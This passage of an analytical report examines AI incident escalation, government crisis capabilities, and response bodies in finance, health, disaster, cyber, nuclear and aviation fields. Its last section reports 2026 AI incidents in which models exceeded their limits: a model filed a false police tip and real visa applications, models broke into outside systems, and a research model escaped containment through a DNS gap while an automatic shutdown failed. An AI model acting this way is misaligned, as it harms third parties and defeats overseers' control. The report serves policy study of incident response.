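| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

A player who picked at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time, depending on the number of options. By the second round, the models did little better than that. Some of the decline may be because the second-round figures leave out the wildfire simulation, which had only one round and in which the models agreed with the students most often.

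The sample is small, with 63 student decisions in the first round and 45 in the second. Another group of students might have chosen differently, and so might ministers. So the scores can't show that a model chose badly or that it could stand in for a cabinet.

The wildfire scenario is the closest of the four to a multi-stakeholder response, since its players represented the federal emergency agency, the Red Cross, a power company and several technology companies. Models may therefore be more useful for rehearsing cooperation than confrontation, but one scenario isn't enough to establish this. Models could at most help organisers find interesting cases to try on people.

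### Would written thresholds catch real incidents?

The European officials wanted escalation thresholds, but a threshold helps only if it identifies the right events. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria and applied them to ten cases. The criteria sort incidents into three categories: *escalate* if the incident needs international coordination, *alert* if other countries should hear about it or may need support, and *discard* if it needs no international response.

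One of the cases began when thousands of people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of people without their consent, including children. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour. The case goes through the criteria like this:

| Criterion | Question | Answer for the Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes, Grok made the images |
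| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military uses? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with weapons of mass destruction, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | No |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | Yes, so assess the images together |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Disputed |
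| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? | Yes |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Not needed for this result |
| 8. Near-miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness elsewhere? | Not needed for this result |

A single image might score only 2 or 3 for severity. Gomez and colleagues report that the criteria correctly led to escalation at step 5, after step 4 had combined the images, but that the combined case still reached only level 3 in every category of harm. Their scale does not account well for distress or loss of dignity, and it has no way to add up several moderate harms. An assessor who followed it strictly would probably issue an alert instead of escalating. The decision to escalate therefore depends on the assessor's judgement, which the threshold is supposed to replace.

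Of the ten cases, five led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to no action. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear role for AI, such as a spying campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool. The alerts concerned an exposed database that researchers accessed in less than three minutes and a coding agent that publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work. The cases that led to no action were a suspected poison plot with no confirmed role for AI, a military targeting system, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

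### Why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four features of current rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Often the rules require a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights, the files needed to run it, counts as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. But a developer that detects the theft may never learn of the harm, because the thief uses the model somewhere else. Once harm has occurred, it may also be too late to do much. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox immediately.

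Most rules also judge each incident alone, so they miss harms that are small individually but serious in total, like the Grok images. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, requires firms to combine incidents that have the same cause. An AI rule could do the same, but someone would have to see reports from several companies to notice that their incidents were related.

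Some thresholds are too vague to apply, and others are so high that serious incidents fall below them. A developer can't easily monitor its logs for an "infringement" of fundamental rights, one of the AI Act's triggers. SB 53 sets clear numerical thresholds, including more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and more than $1 billion in damage, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could meet neither. DORA uses lower and more varied thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

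Harms with no clear beginning are the hardest to catch. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Nobody would respond if this didn't count as an incident, but counting it would set off a permanent alarm. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses rise above a set tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on what to count, then measure it continuously, and only then set a limit, because otherwise each company would decide for itself what level is normal.

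Better triggers alone won't fix these problems, because a trigger depends on agreed definitions and on data that someone has. In most cases, the developer is almost the only party that can see a danger before it causes harm, but it also has the least reason to report it. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour mandatory reporting. Developers can't see every danger, though. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns among the ten cases, and the combined data of every AI company wouldn't have revealed the pattern. This is good evidence for giving a response body many sources of information, whoever makes its decisions.

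The criteria leave out intent, because responders rarely know it early and don't need it to decide whether to escalate. Such criteria would have let RAND's players raise the alarm before they agreed on a culprit. The criteria also avoid the main difficulty with the official definition of a control incident, which depends on whether anyone instructed the agent.

The test used only ten cases, too few to show how often rules miss incidents. The people who wrote the criteria also applied them, and they accept that other assessors might reach different results. Nearly all the cases involved real harm or a real danger, so the test can't show how many false alarms the criteria would raise. Adding harmless events that merely looked alarming would be easy and valuable.

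### Would governments have the means to respond?

A report that reaches the right office achieves little if the office can't act on it. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to work out what a government would need in an AI crisis without predicting which crisis will come. They give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud servers. Without knowing how likely this is, planners can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and what legal power could stop it.

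The researchers collected scenarios of four types: loss of control, an extreme concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid picking only familiar dangers, they chose scenarios that differed on set characteristics, such as whether someone intended the harm. In an older American list, by contrast, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios concerned terrorism.

They then defined 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. For each capability and scenario, a rater considers whether the capability is needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. The rater also scores how much the capability would help and how much damage it would do. So far, the team has rated only 13 capabilities, and at most two people rated each.

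Coordination helped most widely, with mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranking near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. But when the team counted only measures that could change the course of a crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment, the highest share of any capability.

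If this pattern holds, a body that can convene everyone but can't stop anything will help in most crises but will rarely be enough on its own. A government with the power to halt but no working relationships might not know what to halt. The team recommends choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking that trusted contacts exist with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators, which combines a chain of command with a network.

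Loss of control was the most demanding type of scenario. In some of these scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. If each of the 12 has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 will work only about 28% of the time. Even at 99% each, the chance is about 89%. A government that improves its strongest capabilities but leaves one gap may therefore gain almost nothing.

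The team also judged that a government would have to prepare nearly all of the 13 capabilities beforehand. Cyberattacks and biological threats were somewhat easier, because existing government institutions for them could do part of the work.

These findings are best treated as hypotheses. The team calls its results illustrative and isn't strongly committed to the ranking. Its own members made the ratings, often about measures that no government has tried, and the other 52 capabilities could change the order. The full exercise would need thousands of judgements from a much larger group of experts. The ratings also describe what a crisis would require, not what any particular government has.

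The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closer to measuring what governments have. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from Beijing and the University of Cambridge led the work. They assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. The indicators most relevant to incident response were:

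| Capability | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and reviewing them | About 40% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near-misses | About a quarter |
| Notifying other countries and holding joint exercises | Less than 30% |
| Limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment | About a fifth |

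Countries seem better prepared to notice a danger than to stop it or tell anyone else. The low figure for controlling deployment is especially worrying if containment is the capability most likely to change the course of a crisis. The comparison is rough because the two studies define their capabilities differently.

Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income and only three are lower-middle- or low-income, so the sample can't represent the world. The researchers warn against using it to rank countries. Public documents are also an imperfect guide to readiness. A country could score poorly because its well-rehearsed plan is secret, or score well on an impressive published plan even if its officials had never tried to reach an AI company at night.

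## The record of response bodies in other fields

Bank regulators, health officials, firefighters, security engineers, air defence crews and aviation officials have run response bodies for decades. Unlike mistakes in an exercise, theirs caused real losses. But nobody assigned these bodies their structures at random, so one that did well may simply have had an easier problem. The quality of the measurements also varies, with finance having the best numbers and disaster response almost none.

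### Finance: who raises the buffer, and how fast

Regulators can use the countercyclical capital buffer to make banks hold extra capital when lending booms, then lift the requirement in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Raising the buffer is more like tightening the safeguards on a new AI model than halting a runaway agent, because the expense is immediate, the crisis it is meant to prevent may never come, and few people welcome it while business is good.

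Many governments have set up financial stability committees to watch for financial crises, usually including the central bank, the bank regulator and the finance ministry. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, counted 47 of these committees across 58 countries in 2017, up from 12 before the 2008 crisis. The committees are multi-stakeholder bodies only in a limited sense, since nearly all their members are public agencies.

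Most of these committees could do little except talk. Only 13 had a basis in law, a chair, a voting process and some tool for getting things done, and only two of those 13 could set the buffer themselves. The other 11 mostly relied on "comply or explain" powers, under which a regulator must follow the committee's advice or give its reasons for refusing. Edge and Liang then estimated the chance that a country would have the buffer switched on in a given year between 2015 and 2019:

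| Arrangement | Chance of using the buffer |
|---|---|
| Weakest committees | 7% |
| Committees in between | 15% |
| Strongest committees | 21% |
| Strongest committees with two member agencies | 50% |
| Strongest committees with five member agencies | 12% |
| Bank regulator sets the buffer | 13% |
| Central bank sets the buffer | about 18% |
| Committee or finance ministry sets the buffer | 45% to 50% |

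The figures come from several versions of the model, so small differences between rows mean little. The effect of committee size is large, though. Leaving aside their other features, committees with more than three agencies made a country less likely to act than if it had a single authority and no committee. The bottom row is less reliable than it looks, because only six countries let a committee or the government set the buffer.

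The main confounder is the 2008 crisis. A country that suffered badly might both create a strong committee and use the buffer eagerly, without one causing the other. Edge and Liang controlled for the cost of bank rescues, then for the share of bad loans instead, and ran another model that also predicted which countries would have strong committees. The effect remained, but a general political willingness to restrain banks is harder to control for.

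They also report that strong committees responded more to rapid credit growth, the main warning sign. A large rise in credit growth raised the chance of using the buffer from 21% to 50% with the strongest committees, and from 7% to 18% with the weakest. But the chance grew by about the same factor in both groups (2.4 and 2.6), so this is weak evidence that strong committees read the signs better. Edge and Liang take no position on whether raising the buffer was right. A country that left it at zero may have missed a danger or correctly seen none, so they can't count missed dangers or false alarms. The published version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2022), keeps the main findings on committees.

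*Interagency Coordination Bodies and the Speed of Prudential Policy Responses* (Brei and Gadanecz, 2025) compares the timing of 100 pandemic relief measures in 56 countries between January and October 2020. Countries with a coordinating body relaxed the rules for individual banks, such as liquidity requirements, about 20 days sooner than the others. By the model's estimate, 44% of countries with such a body had relaxed these rules after 100 days, compared with 27% of those without one. But countries with a coordinating body first released system-wide buffers about 15 days later than the rest.

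Brei and Gadanecz expected coordination to help most with the rules for individual banks, because the agencies' aims conflict there. A bank regulator wants each bank to be safe, while other officials want all the banks to keep lending. A standing body gives them a place to settle the conflict. Releasing a buffer involves less of that conflict, so the extra meetings may only have caused delay.

Other results are hard to reconcile. Bodies with many members were faster to give relief to individual banks, but Edge and Liang found that large committees were less likely to act at all. Brei and Gadanecz conclude that bodies with stronger powers responded faster, yet in their main estimates for individual banks, bodies that could only discuss and share data were faster than those with stronger powers. Lim, Krznar and colleagues (2013), in *The Macroprudential Framework*, found that countries acted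 faster where the central bank had an important role, while Edge and Liang found no such advantage. They point out that the earlier data described the institutions of 2011, before many of the committees existed. Only 13 countries in Brei and Gadanecz's sample had no coordinating body, so a few unusual governments could shift any of these results.

Regulators were also fairly new to the countercyclical capital buffer. The pandemic was the first downturn in which many countries released it (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020, *The countercyclical capital buffer*). Whoever orders the first serious AI halts will be similarly inexperienced, but those halts may need to happen within hours, and a lead of 20 days is weak evidence about decisions that fast. The finance record is better evidence for slow decisions, such as whether to tighten safeguards before the next generation of models. For those,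 a small committee with at least a comply-or-explain power seems better than a large one that only meets to talk.

### Public health: the delay before an alarm

Only the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), after hearing from an emergency committee of outside experts. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* lists the three criteria: the event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. A declaration comes with non-binding recommendations to governments, so it is closer to a warning than to halt authority.

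Response bodies have often raised the alarm late. According to *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, the West African Ebola epidemic met the legal criteria for an emergency in March 2014, but WHO didn't declare one until August. The paper attributes the delay partly to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, after which WHO's response looked like an overreaction and the organisation became more passive.

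The paper also attributes needless illness and death to the five-month delay. This is plausible, but the region lacked health infrastructure, and no organisation managed to run treatment centres effectively across it. An earlier declaration might therefore have saved fewer lives than the length of the delay suggests. It is also easier to judge in hindsight that the outbreak met the criteria in March than it was at the time.

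The delay was much shorter with COVID-19. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and couldn't reach a consensus, as Chatham House's *Coronavirus* (2020) recounts. The director-general then travelled to Beijing to meet President Xi, and on 30 January the committee advised declaring an emergency. The split delayed that advice by a week, but the outbreak grew in the meantime, so the members had better evidence the second time. Many governments then took few precautions until March, which limits how much an earlier declaration could have achieved.

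During the 2022 mpox outbreak, some committee members feared that declaring an emergency would stigmatise men who have sex with men, and in June the committee advised against it. Think Global Health argues that this backfired because the outbreak kept spreading, which made stigma more likely. In July the director-general declared an emergency although the committee was still divided. He could do so because the final decision was his alone, but he had the same power in June and followed the committee's advice.

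WHO has made several late declarations and only one that critics called excessive, which seems to fit what the voting models predict for a committee that seeks consensus. But researchers have more reason to study late declarations than outbreaks that faded. The committee on MERS, a respiratory disease, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 without advising a declaration, and MERS never became a pandemic. Nobody can say how good the committees' judgement has been overall without counting such cases.

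WHO publishes a statement after committee meetings, and the study that lists the criteria analysed 101 of these statements. Most AI companies disclose less about their decisions to halt or continue. *From PHEIC to PHECs* reports that critics still object to how WHO chooses committee members, how the members deliberate and how they apply the criteria. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, can now declare continental emergencies. It did so for mpox on 13 August 2024, a day before WHO's second mpox declaration. Because either body can declare an emergency, the arrangement works like the either-of-two rule in the voting models.

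The committees also continue to give advice after the alarm is raised. In late November 2026, WHO (2026) updated its recommendations on an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after an emergency committee met. An AI response body would need the same continuing advice, because someone has to reconsider a halt as the facts change.

### Disaster response: one commander, many agencies

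American fire agencies developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s because large forest fires brought together crews that used different terms and answered to different bosses. The system puts everyone under a single temporary structure. An incident commander sets the objectives and oversees sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance. The structure can grow and shrink with the fire, and everyone returns to their own agency afterwards.

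The federal government later made this approach compulsory for all kinds of emergencies. In *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, Moynihan found that it had worked well in forest fires but seemingly failed after Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Moynihan's explanation, in *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2008), is that agencies under a single commander still form a network. They contest one another's authority, coordination gets harder as more of them join, and commanders depend on trust as well as formal control.

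Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) are more critical in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*. They examined how federal search and rescue teams used the system in nine disasters and concluded that it was only a partial solution. It worked best when the responders already belonged to a community, the task was routine for them, and few new groups or improvised arrangements appeared. Disasters tend to violate all of these conditions. Volunteers turn up and local groups start their own rescues, and none of them have been trained in the system.

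A single command can work among different agencies, but there is little evidence that it works well among agencies that have never trained together. Firefighters get regular practice because there are fires every summer. During Hurricane Katrina, federal, state and local officials had to use a structure that many of them barely knew.

The hurricane was also far bigger than a typical forest fire, and this is the main confounder. It destroyed communications and scattered a city's population, so it might have defeated any command structure, and no study could rerun the flood under a different structure to find out. Moynihan notes that none of the official reviews questioned the basic wisdom of incident command. Perhaps the method was sound and badly applied, but it is very hard to test if people credit it with every success and blame its users for every failure.

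Fire season brings wildfire agencies together every year, but AI developers, cloud providers and regulators have no equivalent. Even with full legal authority, a commander appointed during their first joint emergency would be in a position closer to that of officials during Hurricane Katrina than to that of a wildfire commander. Joint drills would help, provided the people who attend are the ones who would respond to a real incident.

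An AI incident is also harder to locate than a fire, which people can usually see. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem with disease outbreaks. *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*, a case study from the IBM Center for the Business of Government, describes how the agency tried to fit incident command to emergencies in which much of the work is finding out what is happening. For AI, this probably means giving the people who read the logs as definite a place in the command structure as the people who carry out the shutdown.

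### Cybersecurity: a coalition without a commander

Conficker, a worm that spread between Windows computers from November 2008, infected millions of machines. Each infected computer generated a list of internet addresses every day and checked them for new instructions. Whoever released the worm could control the whole network by registering only one address on the list. But security researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists, so they could predict the addresses and register or block them first.

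No company or government controlled enough of the internet to respond to the Conficker worm alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* reports that about two dozen technology and security firms, along with universities and other institutes, formed the Conficker Working Group. Membership was voluntary and nobody could give orders. The group went public in February 2009, nearly three months after the worm appeared.

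The next version of the worm raised the number of addresses from 250 to 50,000 a day. SecurityWeek reports that the addresses were spread across 103 country registries, the organisations that manage national endings such as .fr and .in. Most of these registries had no formal relationship with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, and local laws sometimes hindered blocking. The group still persuaded enough registries to cooperate.

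The Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010) considers the domain blocking a success and says the group could have done little about the new version without ICANN and the country registries. It says the group's biggest failure was not getting the infected computers cleaned. Millions of machines still carried the worm because their owners didn't know about it or didn't bother to remove it.

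An independent contractor wrote the review with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, so it is better than a self-assessment. But its evidence came mostly from interviews with people involved, nearly all of whom thought the blocking had worked. Nobody knows what the worm's creators would have done without the blocking. They may have given up because of it, or because the publicity made the worm too risky to use. They also had another way to send updates, because newer versions could pass them directly between infected computers, and in April 2009 somebody used it to install spam software and fake antivirus programs.

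A voluntary AI body would probably have the same strengths and limits. Its members could quickly cut off whatever they control, such as cloud accounts or access to a model. They couldn't remove copies from other people's hardware, and a runaway agent with a second channel could get around a block on the first. ICANN's (2010) review of nearly a year of containment describes work to prepare the internet's naming organisations for later attacks. The contacts and procedures from Conficker may have been more valuable than the result, but a body that starts from nothing in an AI emergency won't have three months to build them.

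### Nuclear warning: false alarms behind a deterrent

The American missile warning system is the clearest example of a command chain tied to a deterrent threat. The threat to retaliate is credible only if the United States can recognise an attack and respond before the missiles land, so staff have only minutes to check a warning. A 1980 U.S. Senate review describes the system's three layers. Satellites and radars sent data to computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and the computers passed warnings to command posts such as the Pentagon's.

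On 9 November 1979, US warning computers showed a large Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live machine, and the system sent the simulated attack across the command network. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was woken and was about to call President Carter when he learned the alarm was false.

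Three more false alarms followed in May and June 1980. UPI (2019) attributes them to a failed computer chip and faulty message design. NORAD constantly tested its lines with messages that looked like real warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced zeros with other digits. Time reports that bomber crews started their engines.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used such episodes to compare two theories. According to one, organisations can run dangerous systems safely for years through backups, training and learning from mistakes. According to the other, normal accident theory, this is doubtful, and extra safeguards can add new ways to fail. Sagan found that the history of American nuclear weapons fitted normal accident theory better than he had expected.

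The false alarms provide evidence for both. Independent sensors stopped the 1979 alarm, because the radar sites told the warning centre that they had detected no missiles. But training exercises and test messages, which are also safety measures, produced false warnings. The faulty test messages could cause them because they travelled on the same lines as real messages and had nearly the same form.

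Luck is the main confounder, because relations with the Soviet Union were calm enough in November 1979 that officers were sceptical from the start. During a crisis, the same officers might have trusted the screen more and the radars less. No real attack ever came, so nobody can tell whether the habit of doubting the computers would have delayed recognition of one. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, worried at the time about "complacency" in handling false alerts.

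The warning system had three levels of emergency call, which helped because crews could start engines without launching anything. Some people think the danger of false warnings has been exaggerated. According to an opinion piece in Warrior Maven, the Senate's review found that officials had never convened a Missile Attack Conference, the highest level. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in 1980 that misleading warnings would recur, but that there was no chance of anyone taking an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer information. That was too strong, since he couldn't know how people would behave in a crisis.

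Fixing the computers took far longer than spotting the errors. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, described delays, rising costs and inadequate performance in an upgrade that had gone on since 1966. In 1985 GAO testified that the false events hadn't stopped. Although NORAD had a clear chain of command, the auditors found no evidence that anybody had submitted the quarterly progress reports Congress had recommended.

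The most direct lesson for AI companies is to keep tests separate from live systems. At NORAD, a simulated attack entered the real warning network, and in Anthropic's visa case, a model being tested reached a real government website. Independent sensors also matter. A cloud provider's record of network traffic could be used to check an alarm, as the radar sites were at NORAD. A state that threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project would probably have no such quick way to identify a false alarm.

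### Aviation: reporting to someone who can't punish

Pilots and air traffic controllers see near-misses that nobody else knows about, and reporting one can mean admitting a mistake. American officials have tried several ways of getting them to do it:

| Period | Who received reports | Protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1968 | Civil Aeronautics Board | Officials could still impose discipline based on other information | The board stopped, since new reports mostly repeated old ones |
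| 1968 to 1971 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Immunity for reporting near midair collisions | The FAA ended it after later data confirmed the first year's findings |
| 1975 | FAA | Immunity, except for recklessness, crimes, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and accidents | No reports in six months |
| Since 1976 | NASA | Confidentiality and limited immunity | A steady stream of reports |

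The early history comes from an old FAA notice and from the agency's chronology, which the blog Get the Flick reproduces in *FAA History Lesson* (2007) and *FAA History Lesson* (2008). Officials twice closed a programme because they thought they had learned enough from it. Ending the study of AI near-misses for that reason would be unwise, because new models fail in new ways.

The FAA's 1975 reporting programme failed. It offered immunity, but pilots would have had to report to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, the pilots' union told the FAA that the system wouldn't work if the FAA received the reports. The FAA then gave the task of collecting them to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. In recent years NASA has received roughly 100,000 reports a year.

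The change of recipient probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all. The FAA also strengthened the immunity, and the new system had decades to earn trust, while the old one had six months. The zero figure comes from an interview with Linda Connell, who ran the NASA programme and has an obvious reason to tell the story that way.

An increase in reports doesn't show that flying became safer. Crashes fell for many reasons, including better aircraft and collision warnings in the cockpit. Changes in procedure can also alter the number of reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety* (1987) treats the FAA's near-collision counts from before and after 1985 separately, because the agency changed how it handled reports that year. A rise in AI incident reports after a new law would need to be interpreted with the same caution.

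Today's immunity is fairly narrow. As Dyer explains in *Aviation Consumer*, a pilot must report within ten days, the violation must be inadvertent and not criminal, and a pilot can use the protection only once every five years. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule but imposes no penalty. These terms give pilots a reason to report quickly without excusing deliberate violations.

Immunity encourages people to report incidents only if they would otherwise risk a penalty. Pilots can lose their licences, but most AI engineers have no licence to lose, and under many current rules their companies face no penalty for keeping an incident quiet. An AI version of the scheme would therefore need an enforcer able to impose penalties, and would have to protect engineers from their employers as well as from the government.

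### The cases side by side

Researchers measured speed most carefully in finance and public health, where decisions were slowest. Nobody seems to have measured both kinds of error for the same body. An empty cell in the table means no measurement or finding turned up.

| Body | Speed | Accountability | Missed incidents | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial stability committees | Relief for individual banks about 20 days sooner; first buffer releases about 15 days later | 13 of 47 had a legal basis, a chair, votes and tools | | |
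| WHO and its emergency committees | A week between COVID-19 meetings; about five months for Ebola in 2014 | Public statements, though critics question how members apply the criteria | Late declarations for Ebola and mpox | One disputed case, swine flu in 2009 |
| Incident Command System | | Official reviews after Katrina didn't question the basic model | | |
| Conficker Working Group | Nearly three months from the worm's appearance to the group's launch | Independent public review that named the group's failures | Millions of computers still infected | |
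| NORAD missile warning | | No evidence of the quarterly reports that Congress had recommended | | Four between November 1979 and June 1980 |
| Aviation reporting | Reports due within ten days for immunity | Confidential reports; the FAA can still find a violation | No reports in six months when the FAA received them | |

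## Case reports: AI incidents of 2026

Bank regulators, fire crews and air defence staff have long records, but none of them had to stop an AI agent. The AI cases from 2026 are fewer and newer, and most of the details come from the companies involved. Still, they show engineers and officials dealing with real AI systems.

The table gives dates for the main cases on the four clocks that measure responsiveness. An empty cell means we found no date.

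| Case | Happened | Noticed | Others told | Stopped or contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors misuse Anthropic models | Over several weeks | April, after an outside tip | | Within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning of it |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | State Department on 8 October | Over by 9 October |
| Anthropic model sends a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police on 7 October | Spam filter kept it from detectives |
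| OpenAI agent bypasses limits on an Australian health statistics site | June | | Australian authorities in September | |
| OpenAI model reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Public by 27 September | More than two and a half hours after the alert |
| US order on two Anthropic models | | | Anthropic by 12 June | Models off from 12 June to 1 July |
| AI companies find weaknesses in cryptography | | | US government by early December | Access to the findings restricted by 5 December |

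### Anthropic: a false police tip and visa applications

Claude Haiku 4.5 made the false tip during an exercise in which it made up example tasks and performed them on randomly selected web pages. Late in the evening of 18 July, it filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's page of unsolved murders, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that it left the name and contact fields blank.

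The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, for reasons officials didn't explain, so it never reached a homicide detective. Only this filter contained the incident. Anthropic didn't control it and probably didn't know about it, and a more convincing tip might have got through.

Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that. The police called the delay unacceptable. Nine days exceeds New York's 72-hour limit but not California's 15-day limit, though a tip that ended up in a spam folder probably wouldn't count as a reportable incident in either state.

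It isn't certain that the tip was a control incident. ABC News reports that Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making any "destructive" submission. They didn't rule out submitting forms. The model therefore breached its operator's limits only if a false murder tip is "destructive". Most people would probably say it is, but the case reveals a weakness in the official definition, because a company that sets looser limits has fewer breaches to report.

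The visa applications are a clearer breach, because the model was supposed to work on a practice copy. Anthropic discovered them in late September too. A check of the May test within two months would have come before the other nineteen applications. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and the White House's Super Intelligence Force on 9 October, then published its own report late that day.

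The people involved disagreed about how serious this was. The Force called it "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. A State Department official said that nobody had compromised or hacked the department's systems. Anthropic considered the newly disclosed incidents less severe than some of its earlier ones. All three could be right by their own standards, so a common severity scale would be useful. Another company running similar tests couldn't tell from these statements whether to stop.

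Anthropic made every decision about the response. It restricted some types of internet access for models in testing, and by December it had revised its evaluation process, EconoTimes reports. It notified each agency involved but didn't name all of them publicly, because some had asked it not to. The Force had demanded full transparency to the public, so the White House's demands conflicted with those agencies' requests. Anthropic's own account of what happened is still the fullest one available to the public.

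An earlier group of incidents got more outside review. In these, Claude models reached the internet from test environments involving other companies and broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic gave METR wide access for an initial eight weeks. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. This is much better than relying on a company's summary. But accountability also requires the power to impose penalties, which METR does not have over Anthropic.

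Anthropic's investigation found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it would take harmful actions to finish a task. A company therefore can't rely on a model to stop when it leaves a test environment.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built new monitoring, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It restarted most of them but kept some closed until staff could review them by hand. Restarting in stages is sensible because a mistake about one environment doesn't put all of them at risk, but Anthropic judged for itself when each was safe.

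### OpenAI: two pauses and a failed shutdown

When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company already had a published policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. It commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the "Critical" level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that some AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed this threshold.

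OpenAI's framework resembles deterrence with red lines, except that the company itself sets the lines, decides whether it has crossed them and imposes the penalty on itself. The framework is also voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have a policy of this kind. Publishing it at least allowed outsiders to ask whether OpenAI was following it.

By 10 August OpenAI had halted some internal work on a new model because of the cyber threat it might pose, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

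Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced a new stopping rule with the pause. Monitoring software should alert OpenAI's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the run.

This rule requires a halt when there is doubt, so OpenAI should miss fewer incidents but have more false alarms. That is reasonable for a training run, because an unnecessary pause mostly wastes the company's own time and money. The same rule would be riskier for a model that hospitals were using.

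About a month later, on 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That was about two hours longer than the August rule allowed.

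The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the software would stop the run. If so, a duty officer should have to confirm that a run has stopped, not only that an alert has arrived. A drill with the automatic shutdown switched off would have been an easy way to test this.

By 27 September OpenAI had announced that it was suspending training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped. So a company can impose an expensive halt on itself without being ordered to, at least when its recent incidents are already in the news.

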